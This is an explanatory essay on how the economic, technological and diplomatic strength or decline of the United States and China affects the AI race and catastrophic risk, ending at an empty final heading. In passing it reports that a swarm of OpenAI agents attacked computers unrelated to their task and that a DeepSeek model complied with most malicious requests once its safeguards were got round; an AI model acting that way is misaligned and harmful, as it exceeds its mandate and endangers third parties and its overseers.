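# How the strength or decline of major powers affects the AI race and the risk of global catastrophe

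## What national strength and decline mean, and where the United States and China stand

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Writers on AI risk and on world politics disagree about whether the rise or decline of either country would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. A global catastrophe is an event that kills or permanently disempowers a large share of humanity. In April 2025, a user of LessWrong, a web forum where many people who study AI risk write, asked whether the world would be safer from advanced AI if the American or Chinese economy weakened sharply, and got no answers. The question is hard partly because "decline" covers several different conditions, and partly because trouble in the country that leads in AI may not have the same effect as trouble in the country that follows.

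### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, currently the large models of firms such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The AI race is the contest, among companies as much as states, to build these systems first and gain from them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of American government spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The American lead therefore belongs mainly to a few companies, and the government's own strength or weakness affects them only indirectly. In China, Segal argues, the Communist Party is in command and directs the efforts of private firms towards its goals.

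Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of its developers and of governments, and nobody can stop or correct it. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the research organisation RAND, says that AI could become a geopolitical actor in its own right, with aims very different from those of any government or company. Such a system would endanger the country that built it as well as that country's rivals, so winning the race would not protect the winner.

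A country is in absolute decline when its output, capacity or influence falls below its own earlier level. For example, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). A country is in relative decline when it loses ground to a rival, even if it is still growing. The IMF also expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026 and the Chinese economy by 4.5%, which would put the United States in relative decline against China on economic output.

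Economic standing is what a country can produce and pay for. Diplomatic standing is its ability to get others to trust its promises, join its agreements and follow its rules. The two can diverge quickly. The American economy kept growing after 2022, but the share of Canadians who call the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% that year to 35% in 2026. In *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, Huang (2026) counts this drop among the steepest.

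A decline may also exist mainly in people's minds, and leaders act on what they believe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the research organisation GovAI, observes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet commentators still describe China as catching up or even winning. Qian calls this more a psychological problem than one of capability.

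### Four routes from standing to risk

A change in national standing could alter the risk of catastrophe by changing the pace of AI. Frontier systems need chips and data centres on an enormous scale, and a country short of money might build fewer of them, which would leave more time for safety research. A change in standing could also affect how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, in time or capability. A developer with a long lead can stop to test a system without being overtaken, though it doesn't have to use the time that way.

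A country's relative strength also affects its leaders' willingness to take risks. A government that sees its position slipping may release an AI system it has not properly tested, or sabotage a rival's, because waiting looks worse. Relative strength also affects whether states can agree to limit dangerous development and whether they trust each other enough to keep the agreement.

An American recession shows how these effects can work against one another. Suppose investors lose confidence and American firms cancel half of their planned data centres. The frontier moves more slowly, which leaves more time to prepare, but Chinese developers carry on and the American lead shrinks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in an essay quoted by Qian that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over China. If that lead were seven months and the recession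 shortened it by four, American firms could deliberately slow down for only three months before Chinese firms passed them. A recession in China would lengthen the American lead and have little effect on the frontier, which American firms set.

AI also affects national strength. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *National Power After AI* that AI will change what national power consists of, much as industrialisation made factories and access to the particular resources they used central to a state's strength. If so, today's output figures may be a poor guide to which country will be strong later.

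### Output, money and computing power

In October 2026, the IMF forecast that Chinese growth would fall from 5% in 2025 to 4.5% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). It forecast American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. Business Standard attributes the Chinese slowdown to higher oil prices, which worsen already weak domestic demand, even though exports are strong. Consumer spending, tax cuts and AI investment support the American economy, although much of the AI investment is spent on imported equipment. The IMF expects Chinese policy support to prevent a sharper slowdown, according to dpa-AFX's *IMF Raises Global Growth Outlook Despite Geopolitical Tensions* (2026).

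The IMF expects consumer prices to rise by 3.6% in the United States and 1% in China in 2026. Adding inflation to expected economic growth suggests that the money value of output will rise by roughly 5.9% in the United States and 5.5% in China, though consumer prices are only a stand-in for the prices of everything an economy makes. China is therefore gaining on the United States in the volume of its output, but not in the dollar value unless its currency rises against the dollar.

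Around 2023, the political analyst Ian Bremmer cited IMF projections in GZERO Media's *Has China's power peaked?* that China's output would rise from 73% of America's to parity around 2030. With constant prices and exchange rates, closing a gap of that size would take about fifteen years at the growth rates the IMF now expects for 2026, or nineteen at those it expects for 2027.

The United States is far ahead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from a research institute that tracks AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States. About 10% ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. Segal gives 75% and 15%, but those figures come from Epoch AI's earlier count of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025. Because the two estimates measure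 different things, the lower 10% figure is not evidence that China's share has fallen.

China's own chip industry is not close to filling the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in the supply of semiconductors. The United States is still vulnerable to one because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026).

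The financial gap is even wider. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state funding, which is large in China. Revenue is a better measure because much of it comes from customers rather than the state. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

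### The gap between the best models

Sources disagree on whether this advantage in resources still produces better models. Stanford's annual AI Index reported in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026), and that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, reached a similar view in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg based this view on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which the Chinese firm DeepSeek had come within a few points of Anthropic.

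Other estimates put the gap at more than half a year. Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach a level that American models have already reached. NIST, the American standards institute, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model and placed it well behind the frontier, according to Inc. Russia (2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the gap could be growing as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) took effect.

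| Measure | Period | American lead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% | Business Today |
| LiveBench | September 2026 | 3% (83.4 against 81.1) | The Business Times |
| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 65 against 47 | Ahmed |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to 2025 | seven months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| NIST evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about eight months | Inc. Russia |

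Much of the conflict between estimates comes from measuring the gap in different units. A small difference in score can correspond to a lag of many months. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 154.0, under 6% more than the 145.3 of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September. Yet OpenAI's o3 had passed Qwen3-Max's score in April 2025, seven months before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Percentages also depend heavily on the test. Within a two-month period, the best Chinese model was 3% behind on LiveBench and 28% behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst, himself noted that only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese and that such rankings shift.

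Measuring the lead in months is more useful for understanding the race, because a developer could use that time to be more cautious. Estimates of the lead in months agree fairly well. Ahmed cites an Epoch AI estimate that China is six to seven months behind and warns that the lag may reach nine. Another Epoch AI finding suggests a shorter gap, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailing the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. Many Chinese models are open-weight, but that figure covers open-weight models from every country.

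### How other countries regard them

Foreign opinion of the two countries has shifted much faster than their output. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In the twenty countries that Pew has polled every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while China's rose from 32% to 46%. Confidence in the American president dropped from 54% under Joe Biden to 21% under Donald Trump. Confidence in Xi Jinping rose from 19% to 31%, which is still low. People now view China more favourably than the United States in 25 of the 36 countries (Pew Research Center, 2026).

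Whether people consider a country a reliable partner is a closer measure of its diplomatic standing than whether they like it, although governments, not publics, negotiate treaties. Schulman and colleagues asked people in seventeen middle-income countries about reliability, and a median of 69% called China a reliable partner, compared with 49% for the United States. Opinion is different in several countries near China. People in India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea still view the United States more favourably than China, and 81% of Filipinos call the United States reliable, compared with 42% for China.

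### Who is declining?

The case that the United States is in decline is strongest on diplomacy. Huang, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, blames tariffs, cuts in aid and disdain for allies. He thinks the reversal in the two countries' standing owes more to American losses than to Chinese gains. Gallup's 2025 ratings, which he cites, fit that view, with China's net approval at minus 1 and America's at a record low of minus 15 across more than 130 countries. On technology, believers in decline can point to the AI Index, as reported by The Next Web. China accounts for 69.7% of AI patent filings and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, while the movement of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89%. Lea concludes that China's progress casts doubt on whether American supremacy in AI can last.

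Huang doubts that the diplomatic loss is permanent. Views of the United States recovered sharply when Biden took office in 2021, and in a yearly survey that asks Southeast Asians which power they would side with, the majority choice has changed three years in a row, never by a wide margin. Qian warns that stories of Chinese advantage often mistake resources for useful capabilities. This weakens the technological argument, because patents and robots are resources. The fall in talent is harder to dismiss, because researchers build the models, but its effects would take years to appear. The present figures suggest that the United States' diplomatic standing has fallen steeply, while its economy is growing steadily and its firms still build the most capable AI models.

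The argument that China has peaked is mainly economic. The political scientist Michael Beckley holds that China's relative rise is over, which matters for AI because, according to one theory, powers become aggressive when they peak. Bremmer, who debated him, lists the reasons for thinking China has peaked, including a decade of slowing growth, heavy debt, foreign controls on chips, hostile neighbours and the concentration of power in Xi's hands. The most serious problem is demographic, as China may lose about 70 million people of working age and gain 130 million elderly people by 2035.

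Bremmer replies that China's economy is still growing, though more slowly, and is growing faster than America's. China could bring 40 million more people into work by raising its low retirement age, and it can still move workers out of farming, which employed a quarter of them when he wrote. He expects it to be ten to fifteen years before low birth rates do serious harm, and he notes that forecasts of Chinese decline have failed for decades. Both men's forecasts have since proved partly wrong. China's growth has kept slowing and the parity that Bremmer expected around 2030 has receded, but other countries, which were supposed to turn hostile and hem China in, have on the whole warmed to it. Pew Research Center also found that people in many of 25 countries had become more likely to name China as the world's top economic power, so its perceived rise has continued while its growth has slowed.

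The argument that China is not peaking in AI rests on how many firms it has. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American firms with dozens of strong Chinese developers, any of which may rise to prominence, as DeepSeek did from near obscurity in early 2025. A setback to one of them would therefore be weak evidence about China's position as a whole. But sustaining so many competitors is expensive. Lea counts more than 1,100 large language models in the Chinese market, describes a brutal price war among their makers, and thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030.

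## The view that a strong leading power can afford caution

Many people who fear advanced AI still want the leading country to stay well ahead, because a large lead lets it slow down at a dangerous moment and still finish first.

### How a lead buys time

Suppose American developers build a system that can do most AI research, and want six more months to make sure they can control it before it designs its successor. If they are twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, they can take the six months and still be six months ahead. If they are only three months ahead, Chinese developers will reach the same stage halfway through the delay, and may continue without comparable checks. If they do, the delay will have done little good, because the first system past the dangerous stage will have been developed without those checks. American developers would foresee this and would probably not pause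 at all.

The example assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Chinese progress does depend on it. Chinese firms train their models on the outputs of American ones, adopt methods that American firms have already proven, and buy training data months after American firms do, at a fraction of the price. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not do these things. An American halt would therefore slow Chinese firms too. The table shows where the leader would stand after a six-month halt.

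| Lead before the halt | If the rival keeps its usual pace | If the rival makes half its usual progress |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 3 months | 3 months behind | level |

The evidence that Chinese firms depend on copying American models is suggestive but thin. ChinaTalk cites the think tank IFP, which estimates that the leading American labs have about sixteen times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts. IFP infers from past trends that this advantage should produce a lead of about thirteen months, and estimates that distillation cuts that lead in half. The distillation estimate rests largely on a few experiments that DeepSeek reported. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) similarly estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power is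 worth a lead of one to two years, and concluded that safety measures cost too little to decide the race. Both predicted leads are longer than the one Epoch AI has measured, as one would expect if Chinese firms were copying on a large scale.

If American firms stopped the copying, their lead would grow, but a halt would then slow Chinese firms less. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that its new safeguards reduce the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them.

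Nobody knows the exact length of the lead in advance, either. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average, with a low of four. If a government relied on the average and halted its firms for six months when the lead was really four, they would end up two months behind, assuming Chinese firms kept their usual pace. A careful government would plan on the low figure, so it could safely halt its firms for less time than its probable lead would suggest.

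### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an early and influential version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. During this period, he writes, developers might need to pause for six months, and might also need to move much of their computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. A country with a healthy lead can give up part of it to do these things. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of two years rather than two months could easily make all the difference, because two months would leave no margin for safety.

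He considers an early treaty unrealistic. If being a few months ahead could bring overwhelming military power, each side would be strongly tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do so. He contrasts this with the nuclear reductions of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so secretly building more could not have overturned the balance in the way a secret AI programme might. He therefore wants the United States to offer China a deal only once it is clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems in exchange for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

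Aschenbrenner warned that the United States could lose its lead, because China could build power stations faster and steal the methods of poorly guarded American laboratories. The two-year lead has not appeared. The present gap is about seven months, which is much closer to his dangerous case than to his safe one.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei has held a similar view since at least February 2025, when he proposed in an interview with ChinaTalk using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and spending part of that time on safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. If the two countries were level, he said, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from his company, Anthropic, set the goal at a lead of 12 to 24 months and argued that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the American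 lead is large.

By September, Amodei wanted American firms to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task in July. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that firms in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

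In the same essay, Amodei calls for a lead over China that is "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He would pursue this by refusing to sell China advanced chips and by cracking down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation. An Anthropic witness, Chhabra (2025), had already told the Senate that, of the factors policy could control, chips and chipmaking tools mattered most to the lead.

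The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than pacing slows America. The larger difficulty is that Amodei wants an extra year or two, and the present lead is too short to provide it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American firms are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Either the controls would have to lengthen that lead considerably, or China would have to slow down too.

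### The leader's government and its values

A lead gives a country time to be cautious, but this view also assumes that its government would use the time well, or at least let its companies do so. Anthropic argues that a close race makes governments reluctant to regulate because they fear falling behind. President Trump has shown the same reluctance while his country is ahead. He opposed calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States must keep its advantage, and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. A president who thinks this way will want to keep a lead rather than use it to slow down. Perhaps he would feel differently with a two-year lead, but his reaction does not support the idea that a longer lead by itself brings more caution. His administration does support some precautions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits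 it with a hotline to China for AI incidents and a voluntary accord that favours outside evaluators.

The view also assumes that the leader's values affect the outcome. Chinese firms with a two-year lead could also stop for six months and still arrive first, so supporters of an American lead need a further reason to prefer it. They point to the political system. Anthropic argues that the reach of authoritarian rule has always depended on people willing to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could replace them. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with such systems could never be removed. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and wants a society that can correct its mistakes.

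Anthropic also notes that only three of thirteen leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It cites a test by an American government body in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and these figures don't show whether those labs are less careful because of their values or because they are behind. If firms that are behind cut corners to catch up, as Anthropic argues, Chinese firms might become more careful once they were ahead.

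A leading power's values matter more for the risk that people misuse AI they control than for the risk that they lose control of it. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

### What the view implies about decline

If a lead allows a country to be cautious, American decline is dangerous because it shrinks America's lead. An economic slump could do this, and so could the steep fall in American diplomatic standing, even if the economy grows, because export controls need help from other countries. NDTV reports that Chinese firms can rent the best American chips remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that this gap in the controls is harder to close since Trump's trade war alienated many governments there. China can also retaliate by restricting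 rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

Chinese decline, by contrast, gives the United States more room for caution. If a slump in China stretched the American lead from seven months to twelve, American firms that halted for six months would still be six months ahead instead of one. If both countries weakened equally and the gap stayed the same, the room for caution would not change.

By this arithmetic, the danger is greatest at parity, when neither side can pause. If the United States declined so far that China pulled well ahead, China could be careful, and only the argument about values would count against that outcome. Some supporters of an American lead also fear parity for another reason. Prasad and Welch argue in *AI Race* that if China drew level and did not expect to stay there, it might be tempted to attack Taiwan.

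### The leader is several firms

A country can have a comfortable lead while none of its companies does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of lightly regulated firms racing one another for market share and investors' money, and thinks this competition is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Suppose that one American firm is two months ahead of another and seven months ahead of the best Chinese firm. If the leading firm pauses for six months, its American competitor passes it after two. The United States stays ahead of China throughout, but the first system past the dangerous stage belongs to a company that did not pause.

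Amodei's own figures support the objection. Freedom Bunker reports that he called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" because, he says, the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Earlier in 2026 the company had held back its Mythos model for about four months, and he said it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

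His answer is to bind all the firms at once. The September essay proposes exempting them from antitrust law so they can agree on limits. By November he had concluded that only legislation would make everyone comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that he wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to develop the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Without an extension, a single wait would shorten the national lead by at most three months, and probably less, since other work could continue. But the wait would recur with every new frontier model, so the losses could add up.

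Coordination looks more feasible than it once did. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September proposal. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, suggests that coordination among American labs might be enough to slow frontier development and preserve the American lead, though it calls this speculation.

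A lead over China weakens the argument that any American regulation would hand victory to Beijing, but it doesn't stop American firms from racing each other. National strength therefore also has to include a government able and willing to restrain the country's most valuable companies, because a rich country without one could have a long lead and still not be cautious.

### Whether American dominance is good in itself

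People who take AI risk seriously disagree about whether the United States should seek a commanding lead. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps bring about the race that Aschenbrenner fears. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century efforts to remove threats to humanity failed because governments put national security first. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, on the same forum, objects to Amodei's treatment of China as an existential threat and favors relying on international institutions instead. Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but thinks Amodei does too little to show that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

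China's response partly supports these critics. According to Alberto, after the September essay the state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. Trying to secure a lead may therefore make Chinese cooperation harder to get, and some critics fear it could even provoke an attack.

Critics also worry that pursuing a lead speeds everyone up. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but believes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Anthropic draws other firms into a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, while the safety standards it sets for them are still badly inadequate. The essay does not oppose an American lead, however. It backs the chip-control bills that Amodei favours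 and rates the American advantage even more highly than he does.

How a country gets its lead therefore matters as much as how long the lead is. If American firms gained six extra months on China by racing to the dangerous stage a year sooner, they would lose twelve months of preparation to gain six. Chip controls can lengthen the lead without bringing that stage closer, so someone can support both the controls and a slowdown.

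## The view that weaker economies delay dangerous AI

Supporters of an American lead want the country to be strong enough to slow AI down by choice, but a weak economy might slow it without anyone choosing to. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, tentatively argued that this would be good. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, a very powerful system whose goals are good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of very powerful AI, wrote the piece years before large language models appeared.

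### Yudkowsky's argument

He pictured a race between capability research, which makes AI more powerful, and safety research, which works out how to give a system good goals and preserve them while the system improves itself. He expected disaster if capability research finished first.

Yudkowsky thought capability research is easy to divide among many people. Each team can contribute a piece, and computing power can make up for a poor understanding of how the pieces work. Safety research is more like mathematics, where one insight has to come before the next, so ten times as many researchers won't finish in a tenth of the time. He concluded that economic growth brings dangerous AI closer faster than it brings the means of controlling it, because the money it supplies speeds up capability research more than safety research. He would have preferred dangerous AI to be due in 2055 rather than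 2035.

One objection is that a richer world would also spend more on safety. He replied that it would spend more on AI research in general too, and that capability researchers would make better use of the extra money. He did not suggest trying to cause a recession, which he thought would be risky and achieve little. He was also much more confident that slower progress in computer chips would help than that slower economic growth would.

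Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, gave a hypothetical example in which dangerous AI takes 1,000 units of work, safe AI takes 2,000, and the world currently does ten units of the first and one unit of the second each year. With no economic growth, dangerous AI arrives after 100 years. If growth increases both kinds of work by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. In both cases safety researchers have done only about 100 of their 2,000 units by then, but slower growth provides about 65 more years in which something else might change, such as a surge of interest in safety.

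### How long a delay is enough

Suppose that capability research needs ten more years at full speed to produce dangerous AI, and that safety research needs twelve years to make such a system safe. Dangerous AI would then arrive two years before it could be made safe. If a weak economy slows capability research by 30%, dangerous AI arrives after 14.3 years instead, and whether safety research finishes first depends on how much the weak economy slows it too.

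| Slowdown in safety research | Capability finishes after | Safety finishes after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 years | 12 years | Safety wins by 2.3 years |
| 10% | 14.3 years | 13.3 years | Safety wins by 1 year |
| 16% | 14.3 years | 14.3 years | Level |
| 30% | 14.3 years | 17.1 years | Safety loses by 2.9 years |

The slump helps only if safety research slows by less than 16%, about half as much as capability research. If both slow by 30%, safety research finishes further behind than in a healthy economy, although the world has four more years to prepare in other ways.

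A mild slump would not be enough even if it spared safety research completely, because capability research has to slow by at least a sixth to take twelve years. The table's figures also hold only if the weakness lasts the whole time, and most recessions end much sooner. A 30% slowdown would have to last nearly seven years to delay capability by the two extra years that safety research needs. The argument therefore applies better to a long stagnation, like Japan's after 1990, than to an ordinary recession.

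### How safety research has changed

Yudkowsky was right that capability research would make good use of money and computing power. His picture of safety research is less accurate today, because much of that research now consists of experiments on large models, in which researchers look for dangerous behaviour, study a model's internal workings, or train it to follow rules. This work requires chips, engineers and often models close to the frontier. Amodei's doubts in 2023 about a slowdown rest on the same point. A slump that delays stronger models also delays the safety research that needs them.

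Suppose that six of the twelve years of safety work are pure thought, which a slump cannot slow, and that the other six slow down as much as capability research does. Safety work then takes 14.6 years and finishes slightly too late. It would finish in time only if less than about 5.3 of the twelve years depended on money, chips and new models. The true share is unknown. A company short of cash might cut safety research first, because it brings in less revenue than new products do. But researchers can often study a large model with far less computing power than it took to train, so a shortage of chips might hurt them less. If AI systems come to do most safety research themselves, even the thinking will depend on computing power, and extra years without it will be less useful.

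Katja Grace accepted the rest of the argument in 2013 but thought growth would have the opposite effect on how people work. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, she observed that growth without a rising population means each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher who wastes less time in traffic can follow a line of thought further before retiring and leaving it to a beginner. Growth would then make research more sequential, which should favour safety. This is convincing where growth makes individual researchers more productive, but less so where it gives AI companies larger budgets to spend on more staff and chips.

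### Side effects of a weak economy

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought the argument required too many things to be true at once. He listed five, including that AI will determine how good the future is, that it will arrive fairly soon, and that safety depends on a theory that takes years of sequential thought. He gave each no more than even odds, and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make a likely event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. He put odds of between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favor of the steps he thought mattered, for a combined probability of between 50% and 66%.

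Christiano's other objection matters more for great powers. He argued that growth speeds up wars and accidents less than it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as improving education and government. A faster-growing world would therefore go through fewer wars before reaching any given stage of technology. People who are fighting a war or trying to prevent a collapse are also more likely to switch on an AI system they would otherwise have delayed. Yudkowsky replied that faster growth brings that decision forward and leaves less time to prepare for it. He still leaned towards slow growth afterwards, but both he and Wei Dai had become less confident.

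The cause of the weakness may matter as much as its size. A financial crash would take money away from AI companies, but a slump caused by hostility between the United States and China might bring them more. Kawoomba, a pseudonymous commenter, pointed out that research is such a small part of the economy that almost anything else can outweigh the effect of growth on it. Kawoomba's example was a cold war between the two countries, which would slow growth but greatly speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed about the small share of research but did not comment on the example. Kawoomba also assumed that governments spend far more on research than companies do. Segal's figures suggest that this is no longer true of American AI, though a government that thought its survival depended on AI could change that quickly.

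People may also accept more technological risk when they are poorer. Voters who want growth to return might welcome powerful AI and have little patience with people who urge caution. One participant expected richer societies to spend proportionately more on work with no short-term return, such as AI safety. Another feared that a stagnant society would become bitter and cutthroat. But years of disappointing growth might instead make people pessimistic about technology in general. These were guesses about public opinion, and they apply mainly to countries where public opinion can restrain AI companies.

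### Jones on when to stop

Economists have since modelled the trade-off between growth and catastrophe more formally. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions a society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. In his simplest model, summarised in Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance's *Markus Academy Chad Jones 26 May 2023* (2023), a planner decides how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption and adds to the chance of extinction, and the danger ends when the planner stops. The planner chooses the number of years that maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the benefit people get from consumption.

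The best-known result, reported in The Digital Speaker's *AI*, is that if AI raised growth to 10% a year and carried a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe over 40 years in return for incomes about fifty times higher by the end.

That willingness depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists call γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling a person's income benefits them equally whether they are rich or poor. When γ is 2, doubling is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, the planner uses AI for 40 years when γ is 1, but stops after four and a half years when γ is 2, having accepted a 4.4% risk of extinction.

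The same calculation gives a reason to fear decline. With γ at 2, the planner stops at a fixed level of income. A society that starts out 10% poorer takes about a year longer to reach that level, so it accepts a risk of 5.4% instead of 4.4%. It continues for longer because poorer people have more to gain from another year of fast growth.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner on growing out of danger

Jones treats stopping as perfectly safe, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) do not in *Existential Risk and Growth*, because nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases already exist, and a society that stagnates still faces those dangers. Aschenbrenner, who later argued for a two-year American lead, wrote the first version of the paper alone and warned in it that even a short stagnation could greatly curtail humanity's future.

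In the 2024 paper's simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the yearly risk added up over all future time. A society that spends 50 years at a level of technology with a yearly risk of 0.1% adds 0.05 to X. Spending only 25 years there adds 0.025. Faster growth can therefore raise the risk over the next decade and still lower the total, as long as later technology makes the world safer. If growth stops for good, the yearly risk stays the same, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

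A second model explains why the world might become safer. Society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, and the yearly risk is

δ = k · A^α · x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and k is a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make three assumptions about the exponents:

- α is above zero, so that better technology is more dangerous if people do nothing about it.
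- β is larger than α, so that a society can become safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety.
- β is also above 1, so that each further sacrifice for safety achieves less than the one before.

At first, consumption is worth so much that the best policy is to spend nothing on safety, and the risk rises. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from dying, so they give up more consumption for safety, and eventually the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. The risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

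Temporary changes in the pace of technology have small effects in their own simulation. With growth of 2% a year, γ at 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year standstill at today's risk would lower it by roughly the same amount, though permanent stagnation would be fatal in this model.

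### How well the growth models fit AI

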